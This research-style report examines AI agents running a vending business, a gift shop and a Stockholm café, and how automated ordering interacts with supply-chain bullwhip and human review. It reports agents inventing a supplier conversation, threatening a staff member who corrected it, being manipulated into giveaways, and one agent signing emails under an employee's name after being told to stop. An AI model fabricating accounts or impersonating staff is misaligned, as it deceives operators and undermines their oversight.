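Andon Labs has put language-model agents in charge of office vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Because these trials involve real goods, workers and customers, they can reveal mistakes that a simulator's designers didn't anticipate. The agents' freedom to spend money varied widely between trials, and in the earliest one a person handled every order.

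### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran Project Vend with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. In phase one, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop made up of a small fridge, baskets of snacks and a self-checkout tablet. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices, decided when to restock and took requests from employees over the office chat system.

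Claudius could not buy anything by itself. Its email tool did not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, although the agent didn't know this. Andon Labs' staff also filled the fridge. They could have refused a foolish order, but they let the agent buy many metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. The staff presumably wanted to see what the agent would do, so this is weak evidence of how well an ordinary reviewer would catch a bad order.

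The demand for cubes began when one employee light-heartedly asked for a block of tungsten. Others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what it would have to pay. It gave discount codes to people who argued with it and gave some goods away. It also passed up a profitable sale. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

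Restocking was one of the better parts of Claudius's work. The agent kept track of its stock, reordered when products ran low and quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk. Most of the mistakes that Anthropic lists concern prices. For example, Claudius kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

The invented details are more worrying for ordering. For a time Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", supposedly an Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. In a real business, the invented conversation would do more damage than the blazer promise, because an agent that relies on a delivery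 nobody promised will count goods that are not coming.

Corrections did not last either. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent announced it would end the discount codes but was offering them again within days.

### Phase two and the missing payment button

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers phase two, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the business as Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices and delivery times in a web browser, and collect payment from customers before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

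In phase two, Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything, which means the phase didn't test unreviewed orders. Anthropic doesn't report how often the person refused, so the check might explain much of the improvement or almost none of it.

Anthropic thinks required procedures were among the changes that helped most. When somebody asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it answered. Its prices went up and the waits it quoted got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic's view is plausible, because selling below cost was the most obvious fault of phase one. But nobody can say how much of the profit came from the procedures, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and the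 employees were getting tired of haggling.

### One agent supervising another

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

Most of the generosity returned as refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Both cost the shop the item's full price. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. That implies at least 800 approvals, or about 89% of the total. A good manager might also approve most requests if most were reasonable. Anthropic judged that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour Cash, its chief executive.

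The likely reason is that both agents ran on the same model. If an ordering agent makes ten bad orders in every hundred, a reviewer that catches a random half of them leaves five. A second copy of the same model may miss all ten, because the errors that led the first copy to place the orders would also lead the second to approve them.

An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the agent supervising Claudius, supported the deal when it should have questioned it, and both agents were ready to commit to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Seymour Cash called it off after a member of staff told them that an American law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures.

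Seymour Cash was also careless with figures. In one message that Anthropic reproduces, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence".

The supervisor's authority was also fragile. During a staff vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius then announced that a human colleague had won the job of chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this. Requiring a supervisor's approval gives little protection if an ordering agent can be wrong about who its supervisor is.

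Dividing the work seems to have been more useful than supervising it. A third agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. This evidence comes from one business with no comparison, so it justifies testing the arrangement but not generalizing to other agents.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic's employees had grown used to Claudius, so Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both the phase-one and phase-two versions. The reporters soon manipulated the agent into giving goods away. It also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

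These customers were trying to make the agent fail, so the result does not predict the losses of an ordinary office vending machine. It is better evidence about security, because the reporters had no special access and could only talk to the agent. A company whose ordering agent reads messages from customers and suppliers has to expect a few senders to try the same. If the ban on direct payment also applied in the newsroom, a person must have carried out the strange purchases in the phase-two version.

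### Andon Market, San Francisco

The agent at Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in April 2026, had much more freedom. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on a Claude model.

Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website, that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without a person approving them first. It asked "the Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, but the credit card makes the claim credible. Andon Labs' founders wrote that they were "monitoring every interaction". In the terms used earlier, the agent places the orders and people check the results later.

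Setting up the shop went quite well. Luna studied the neighbourhood, chose the goods, haggled with suppliers, and arranged internet access, rubbish collection and a security system, according to NBC News, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna also interviewed and hired two people, who open the shop, greet customers and stock the shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported.

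The choice of stock was less convincing. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) is named after an early mistake, when the agent apparently ordered too many different kinds of scented candle. Stocking twenty kinds doesn't bring in twenty times as many candle buyers, so some of each kind will probably sit on the shelf.

Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The report also describes a staff schedule so muddled that the shop had to close for three days. This was not an ordering error, but the shop could not sell its stock while it was closed.

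Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent on running the shop in its first weeks, while a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report gives it as the loss. According to the same summary, Luna calculated that the shop needed to bring in about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes $250 of that. If the $500 means sales, the other $250 would have to pay two full-time workers and buy the goods, which looks far too little for San Francisco. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that this was unlikely.

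Luna, the agent, still had trouble remembering things in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody first had to remind it of a staff policy it had written itself.

### The Stockholm café

The café, which opened in mid-April 2026, is the hardest of these tests for an ordering system because bread and fresh food spoil within days. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, started with a budget of a little over $21,000. In May, less than $5,000 of it was left, after sales of more than $5,700, according to an Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the early loss is a poor measure of how well the agent bought stock.

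Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people to make the coffee. It also handled the daily restocking. The odd purchases all reached the café, so it seems nobody stopped them.

Willison (2026), a software developer who follows language models, quotes Andon Labs' own account of the first week, in which the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf visible to customers, which they called the Hall of Shame.

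The order that made the most headlines was for 3,000 rubber gloves. Two baristas who each used 20 a day would take 75 days to use them up. The order was wasteful but did little harm, because gloves keep. The agent's bread orders did more harm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

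When a columnist visited in June, the café was still selling avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches and two kinds of bun, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). By November, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a later visit. Rubel Ali, a barista, said Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much went unsold. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

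By then, Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. Kenh14 first blames the upgraded agent, but it also dates the decision to the summer and describes the upgrade as preparation for the winter. So the earlier Gemini model may well have made the decision, in which case the OpenAI model's mistake was not reversing it.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café sold to fewer than ten customers on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales. At $5 a purchase, ten purchases would bring in $50, compared with at least $200 a day in the café's first weeks. The empty display case probably explains some of the fall, but the cold weather and the novelty wearing off might too.

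### Does forgetting explain the errors?

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the café's odd orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She told the Associated Press that when an old order drops out of the window, the agent "completely forgets" what it has bought.

This plausibly explains some of the errors. An agent that relies on its own memory may order the same goods twice, whereas a conventional system counts every open order in the inventory position. Several of the other mistakes have little to do with past orders.

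| Error | Could forgetting past orders explain it? |
|---|---|
| Too much bread | Yes, if the agent ordered again while bread was already on its way |
| Bread ordered too late | Hardly. The agent missed a deadline |
| 3,000 gloves | Only if it bought them in several batches |
| 120 eggs | No. The agent ignored or did not know what equipment the café had |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes | No. It remembered the spoiled tomatoes and chose a bad remedy |
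| Toilet-seat covers put on sale | Partly. It seems to have forgotten what they were for, but this does not explain why it bought 1,000 |
| No fresh food since the summer | No. It remembered the waste and overreacted to it |

The empty display case is the most serious of these, and a longer memory might have made it worse. Suppose a bun costs the café 1 and sells for 3. A missed sale then costs 2 in lost profit and a wasted bun costs 1, so the critical ratio is about 0.67. The café should stock enough buns to meet demand on two days out of three, which means throwing some away on most of those days. A customer who leaves without a bun may also leave without a coffee, which makes it worth stocking more. Eliminating waste makes sense only if a missed sale costs almost nothing.

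The decision also hides the evidence against it, because the café records no bun sales and its sales data therefore can't show how many customers want them. This is the most extreme form of censored demand. The baristas could see that demand every lunchtime, and the café has a wall telephone for customers to give Mona comments, but Kenh14 reports that it only repeated the opening hours.

These errors need different remedies. A list of open orders would prevent most double ordering, a reliable description of the kitchen might have prevented the egg order, and an order limit could have caught the glove order. None of these would have fixed the missing buns, because the agent failed to order any.

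### How much can a few staged shops show?

The results from the café and Andon Market are weak evidence of whether an agent can run a shop profitably. Many new cafés run by people lose money in their first six months, and neither business has a comparable human-run shop to measure it against. The founders told Observer that they wanted to test the agent rather than earn a retail margin. Some of the takings also come from people curious about an AI manager.

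Publicity is a further problem. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Market a shop with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. That is harsh, since the founders publish their agents' failures, but those failures also get the company into the news. Headlines also conflict. PYMNTS ran *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, while Landymore's headline about the same café has Gemini driving it out of business.

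Nearly all the evidence about ordering consists of anecdotes that people repeated because they were funny. The café displays its worst purchases on a shelf, while the hundreds of ordinary milk and coffee deliveries that presumably arrived as they should get no such attention. One absurd order in 50 would be alarming, but one in 5,000 might be better than a tired café owner manages, and the published stories are consistent with either rate.

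The real shops are better evidence of what kinds of mistake are possible. A single case is enough to show that an agent with a company card can buy eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them, or stop buying food altogether for months. A simulator would have shown these mistakes only if its designers had thought to model the stove and the customers who walk out.

The agents succeeded at tasks with a clear end, such as finding a supplier, getting a permit and signing up for internet access, where somebody else usually notices if the result is wrong. They needed supervision even on these tasks. PYMNTS reports that Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with an Andon Labs employee's name, and used another colleague's name after being told to stop. Bread, however, has to be ordered every day, and each order depends on an accurate record of the previous ones. Conventional ordering systems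 already do this well, so a business that wants to use an agent has little reason to give it that job.

Andon Labs could settle much of this from its own files. If it monitors every interaction, it should have a record of each order, the stock at the time and what later sold. Anyone with those records could count the bad orders and calculate what a simple reorder rule would have bought on the same days.

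## Can one system's errors spread through a supply chain?

When the Stockholm café bought 3,000 rubber gloves, its supplier recorded the sale. A supplier that forecasts from its own sales could mistake this for growing demand and order more from the manufacturer, although the café had enough gloves for months. One café is too small to mislead most wholesalers, but a chain with hundreds of shops could easily do so.

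Companies' orders tend to fluctuate more than their sales, and the fluctuations tend to grow at each stage further from the customer, an increase known as the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that distributors' orders for Procter & Gamble's nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders swung more than customers' purchases, and orders to the company's chip division swung even more.

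### Why orders swing more than sales

A shop that always orders up to the same level causes no bullwhip effect. If it sells 23 units, it orders 23, and its supplier sees the same pattern of demand as the shop. Lee and colleagues show that this is the best policy under four conditions: the shop doesn't use recent sales to revise its forecast, the supplier can always deliver, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. Dropping any one of these conditions can make orders more variable than sales.

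| Cause | What the buyer does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast updates | Treats a rise in sales as a sign of more to come, and orders more than it sold | Let the supplier see sales to customers, or have one company order for the whole chain |
| Rationing | Orders more than it needs because it expects to receive only part of it | Share out scarce goods by past sales instead of by order size |
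| Batching | Saves up several days' demand and orders it all at once | Make orders cheaper to place, and spread them over the week |
| Price changes | Stocks up when the price is low, then stops ordering | Keep the price steady |

Suppose a factory has 150 units and two shops need 100 each. If the factory divides its stock in proportion to orders, each shop gets 75. If one shop orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50, so both have a reason to exaggerate. The factory may then receive orders for 400 units when customers want 200. Cisco's order book contained duplicate orders for much the same reason.

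Ordering software can limit the spread of errors or make it worse. Electronic orders cost little to send, so buyers have less need to batch them. But a program that revises its forecast every night passes each revision on to the supplier.

Researchers running earlier experiments had attributed the bullwhip effect to human error, especially people forgetting about goods already on order. Lee and colleagues showed that it also arises when buyers make no mistakes. Orders from a perfectly programmed system can therefore mislead its supplier, and human review would not prevent this if the reviewer only checked that each order suited the shop.

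### How much a moving average adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate how much forecasting contributes. They also published the result as a journal article, *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000). Suppose a shop forecasts by averaging the last p days of sales, and orders up to L days' worth of that average, where L is the lead time. If each day's demand is independent of the others, then:

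order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. With a lead time of four days and a five-day average, the ratio is at least 1 + 8/5 + 32/25 = 3.88.

Suppose the shop sells 10 units more than usual one day. The five-day average rises by 2, so the order-up-to level rises by 8. The shop orders 10 extra units to replace what it sold and 8 more to reach the new level, which makes 18. Five days later, the busy day drops out of the average and the level falls by 8, so the shop orders 8 fewer units than usual. Each day's sales therefore affect one order with a weight of 1.8 and a later one with a weight of −0.8. This makes the variance of orders 1.8² + 0.8² = 3.88 times the variance of sales, and the standard deviation nearly twice as large.

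Averaging over more days reduces the effect, while a longer lead time increases it.

| Days in the average | Minimum ratio, 4-day lead time | Minimum ratio, 8-day lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.88 | 9.32 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 1.48 |

But a longer average is also slower to pick up a real change in demand.

The ratio is exact when the order-up-to level is a multiple of average demand. A system that also re-estimates its safety stock will add more variation. The formula also assumes that the shop can return goods free of charge whenever the rule calls for a negative order, though Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference.

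The assumption matters more further up the chain. If a wholesaler applied the same rule to the shop's orders, the 10 extra sales would make it order 32 units more than usual, then 29 fewer, then 6 more. The variance of its orders would be about 19 times that of customer demand. This figure is only a rough guide, because a real wholesaler usually can't send back goods it no longer wants. But a small change can still grow quickly when each company sees only its customer's orders.

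### Agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s that demonstrates the bullwhip effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case ordered but not yet supplied costs 1.00. Deliveries take weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers want four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on, so every later swing in orders comes from the players' decisions.

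Long and colleagues put a language-model agent in each role and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The table shows average total costs in the 20-week game.

| Team | Average cost | Difference from students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3,207 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | +121% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | −35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with customer demand shared and a budget cap | 1,063 | −67% |
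| Best Qwen model, with the same two changes | 652 | −80% |

The best result came from a very small model that anyone can download, but it is unclear which one. Long and colleagues name Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in their detailed results.

The 80% saving also makes most of the students look worse than they were. The 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, and a few very expensive games raised the average. The median team's cost was 1,735, so the best agents cost about 62% less than a typical team. GPT-5 mini's cost was a third below the students' average, but seven of the 11 teams did better. Long and colleagues had also left out a twelfth team, whose cost of 208,920 would have made the students' average much worse.

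When a central program sent every agent the amount customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than they did with the current week's figure alone.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same instructions and customer demand each time, to see how much the results varied. This variation matters because a company that buys an agent has only one supply chain and may not get the average result.

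| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The worst runs cost about twice the average. Long and colleagues put the variation at 26% to 45% in their text, but their table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. The table's figure matches the average and standard deviation they report, so the text is probably wrong.

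They call the underlying problem agent bullwhip, meaning that the same company's order in the same week differs between repeated games, and that these differences grow upstream and over time. The ordinary bullwhip effect is about how much a company's orders change from week to week within one game. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 were nearly the same in every game, while the wholesaler's varied more and the distributor's and factory's varied a great deal. Each company's orders also became less consistent between games as the weeks passed. A conventional program with no random element can still produce the ordinary bullwhip effect, but not agent bullwhip.

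In real use, demand varies as well, so Long and colleagues split the total variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents' decisions

The first part is the variance of the average order across the possible patterns of demand. The second part is the variance between runs that share the same demand, averaged over the patterns. For example, a factory might face two equally likely patterns, ordering 90 or 110 cases under one and 140 or 160 under the other. The average orders are 100 and 150, so the demand-driven variance is 625. Within each pattern, orders differ from their average by 10, so the decision-driven variance is 100 and the total is 725. Perfect information about customers could eliminate at most the demand-driven 625.

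Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week to isolate the effect of the agents' decisions. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew upstream and over time. This is strong evidence that the agents created the instability themselves, at least in this game.

A simplified mathematical model helps explain the growth. Suppose an agent sets its target five cases too high one week for no good reason and corrects it the next. It orders five cases too many and then five too few, and its supplier can't tell these changes from real changes in demand. If each company smooths its forecasts by giving the latest order a 20% weight, and aims to hold three weeks of forecast demand, the variance of such an error grows at least 2.6 times at each further stage and is nearly 18 times as large after three. The same multiplier applies to real changes in demand.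 The agents don't necessarily follow these rules, and the model allows negative orders, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

### Voting, budget caps and further training

Long and colleagues tried to reduce random variation in an agent's answers by asking it 10 and then 100 times for every order and using the most common answer. The runs still varied about as much as before, and extreme orders remained. Using the median answer made little difference.

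Long and colleagues think this is because the agents have no stable ordering policy and make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods on the way. In their mathematical model, voting also leaves small differences between runs whenever several answers are almost equally common, and the supply chain then amplifies those differences. Systematic mistakes alone can't explain why runs differ, because an agent that made exactly the same mistake every time would produce identical runs.

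A budget cap worked better. Each agent could spend only a fixed amount over the game, so it couldn't respond to a shortage with an enormous order. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. In the 25-week game, it cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. Errors have more time to build up in the longer game, which may be why the cap helped Qwen more there.

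The cap was easier to set than it would be in a real business. In the longer game, Long and colleagues based it on twice the total customer demand, which no company knows in advance. Reaching the cap near the end of a game also does little damage, because most of the blocked orders would have arrived after the game was over, whereas a real shop would still have customers to supply.

The third remedy was to train the model further. The program played groups of simulated games with random demand and compared the decisions that the same company made in the same week of each game. It then adjusted the model to make decisions followed by lower costs more likely. All four roles shared one model, which learned from every stage. The table compares the results for Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game.

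| Version | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Original model with budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Model trained on all four roles | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The trained model's worst run cost less than the original model's average run. The cap made costs about as consistent as training did and required no access to the model's internals, but the average cost was higher than with training. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

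Training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs made the agents perform worse than with no extra training, and extreme orders persisted. Long and colleagues conclude that good training needs information about costs across the whole chain. However, the most successful training of the shared model also scored each agent on its own later costs rather than on the total, so learning from all four positions at once may have made the difference. Either way, the companies would have to pool their data, which independent firms may be unwilling to do.

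### Why other researchers found agents steadier than people

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, took a more favourable view of agents' stability in the same game. They tested teams of DeepSeek and GPT models 32 times each over 20 weeks, with customer demand varying randomly between zero and eight cases. Orders still became more variable upstream, but the agents' orders had an average variance of 29 to 58, compared with 8,434 for people in a replication at the University of Texas at Dallas and 1,148 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

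A few human games with extreme variance account for most of that gap. The median variance was 20.5 for the Texas players and 30.9 for the Wisconsin players. For the agents it was 18.7 with DeepSeek-V3 and 23.1 with GPT-4.1, so these models were about as steady as a typical human player. Teams of the more advanced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 were clearly steadier, with medians of 12.3 and 13.9.

This doesn't contradict the evidence of agent bullwhip, because Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders changed within each run of the game. Suppose a factory's agent orders 10 cases every week in one run and 30 every week in the next. Its orders are steady within each run, but their level is unpredictable from one run to the next. Demand also differed between Jiang and colleagues' runs, so they could not isolate the differences caused by the agents' decisions.

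The student teams' costs also varied enormously, and agents can be more consistent than people. But agents can still be too inconsistent for a company that already uses a conventional program, which gives the same answer every time.

The missing extremes may be a general feature of simulated people. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave language models the tasks from nine operations experiments, including the Beer Game. The models often reproduced the average effects that researchers had found in people, but missed the spread and the extremes of human decisions. Thirty-two copies of one model are therefore less likely than 32 people to include a player who panics and orders thousands of cases. These were older models without special training in reasoning, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

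Jiang and colleagues also found that giving one upstream company a more advanced model, while leaving the others unchanged, lowered that company's costs but raised the chain's total costs. The upgraded agent still received only its own customer's distorted orders, and still gave too little weight to goods on the way. Upgrading the model at all four companies reduced total costs, as did showing every agent the stock and unfilled orders at all four stages. But Long and colleagues found that sharing details of stock and goods on the way brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse, so a company can't assume that sharing this information would help its own agents.

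### Do companies that share a vendor make the same mistakes?

Many retailers buy ordering software from the same few vendors, and many agents run on the same few language models. If a shared system overestimates demand, all its users might order too much at once. Because these errors are shared, they add up instead of partly cancelling out the way separate errors do.

Suppose a manufacturer supplies 100 shops, and each shop's order is typically 10 units too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the total is typically off by 100 units. If every shop makes the same error, the total is off by 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the errors of every pair of shops raises the typical total error to about 330. A similarity too weak for any single shop to notice could therefore cause the supplier serious trouble.

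This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that real systems' errors are correlated. The Beer Game experiments can't show this either, because their supply chains have only one company at each stage, so no two competitors ever order from the same supplier.

The best evidence of companies' software acting at the same time concerns the timing of orders, not their size. Lee and colleagues describe factories whose planning software ran monthly and sent out orders almost simultaneously. Some of their suppliers received more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week of the month.

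The timing of shops' orders can cause large swings in a supplier's daily demand, even if every order is correct. Say 20 shops each sell about 20 units a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and order once every five days. The supplier receives orders for 400 units a day on average. If four shops order each day, the standard deviation of the daily total is about 27 units. If each shop picks its day at random, it is about 181. If all 20 order on the same day, it is about 800, because the supplier receives orders for around 2,000 units that day and none on the other four. A software vendor could cause this by accident if it gave all its customers the same default ordering day, and could easily fix it by giving them different days.

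Companies have also lost a shared vendor's software at the same time, as Blue Yonder's customers did after an attack in 2024. The attack shows that firms can depend on the same system, but an outage is a different failure from a working system giving every customer the same wrong quantity.

Ordering errors at different businesses are probably only partly correlated. A conventional forecasting system uses each retailer's own sales, prices and costs, so two shops with identical software can get quite different orders. Language-model agents may behave more alike because they have the same general training at every business. Two agents given the same news report about a coming shortage might both order extra stock. But human buyers also respond to the news, and they bought ahead of tariffs in 2025. The software's effect should therefore be judged by how much correlation it adds to what already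 exists among human buyers.

Competitors' ordering agents might make the same errors at the same time even if they use different models. Jiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the order variance of their best DeepSeek and GPT teams, and concluded that both had arrived at nearly the same strategy. This is weak evidence that competitors' agents would err together, because two teams can have the same variance while ordering too much in different weeks, and a test on 32 games can miss a real difference.

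Sharing a system can also make a supply chain more stable. Lee and colleagues suggest having one company forecast and order for the whole chain, which stops each stage from overreacting to orders from the stage below. Procter & Gamble did something similar with Walmart for nappies, and the successful training experiment used copies of one model in all four roles. But a mistake in the shared forecast would reach every stage at once, and no company would have a separate forecast that might reveal it.

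## Does human review make the orders better?

A person who checks orders can add a judgement that is independent of the shared forecast. Researchers can test whether this improves the orders, because a company can record both the system's proposal and the person's change, called an override. Overrides have raised profit in some trials and lowered it in others, and the effect depends heavily on the kind of product.

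### Store managers who order early

*Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) compares the orders that a supermarket chain's system advised with the orders that managers at five stores placed, across 19,417 combinations of product and store. The managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones.

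Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that a chain's store managers added value by allowing for the cost of unpacking and the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring, both of which the chain's ordering system left out. Suppose a shop sells most of its washing powder on Saturdays. The system times the order so that ten cases arrive on Saturday morning, which keeps stock low but means staff have to unpack them while customers queue at the tills. A manager with room on the shelf can order the cases for Wednesday instead.

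The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. So if people keep making the same useful change, the company should probably build it into the software. The benefit of the managers' own changes is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of orders rather than running a trial in which some stores could not change their orders.

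Other managers' timing looks less sensible. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about a field experiment, describes store managers who kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing.

### Two trials with buyers of car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, reports a stricter test at an American car parts retailer. The retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' rejections in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

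The vetoes reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The buyers' advantage on new products probably came from information from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, so the retailer has almost no sales records for a new part. The manufacturers that supply the dealers know how the part is selling, and buyers told the researchers that they often discussed such things with suppliers. Most of the retailer's products were older, so the vetoes reduced total profit.

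These buyers were deciding whether to keep a product, not how many units to order. All their vetoes kept products, so the loss may partly reflect a reluctance to drop them.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite average effect at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast for some products before an inventory algorithm used it, while the software worked alone on others. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92%.

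The trial covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and a small share of the products produced nearly all the gain. The table uses figures from Kesavan and colleagues' appendix and ranks products by their gross margin in the previous year, meaning units sold times the margin on each.

| Products, ranked by last year's gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit | Share of the total gain |
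|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | Raised it | 66% |
| Second tenth | Raised it | 31% |
| Third tenth | Raised it | 10% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths, and the lowest | No clear effect | 3% |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | Lowered it | −10% |

If the merchants had reviewed only the top 30% of products, the company would have made slightly more money for less than a third of the work. A company can rank its products this way before anyone reviews them, so it can apply this result, though the best cut-off will differ between companies. The merchants spread their changes almost evenly across established products, changing 82% of the forecasts in the more valuable half and 79% in the less valuable half.

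Perhaps people should change the forecast and leave the final decision to the software, but the two trials also differed in their tools and in the decisions being made. Even the second trial was not about daily replenishment. The average part was added to about five stores and removed from about 21, so many of the decisions were probably about which stores should carry a part at all.

### Information and noise

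A reviewer can make a forecast worse even when some of the changes are well informed. The appendix to the 2025 trial shows why:

variance of the new error = variance of the system's error + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when the reviewer tends to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. These changes reduce the variance only if this effect outweighs the variation they add.

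The earlier product's demand over seven days has a standard deviation of 15.9 units, or a variance of 252. If a reviewer makes changes with a standard deviation of 8 units that are unrelated to the system's errors, the variance rises to 316 and the shop needs about 12% more safety stock. If the changes instead remove half of every error, the variance falls to 63.

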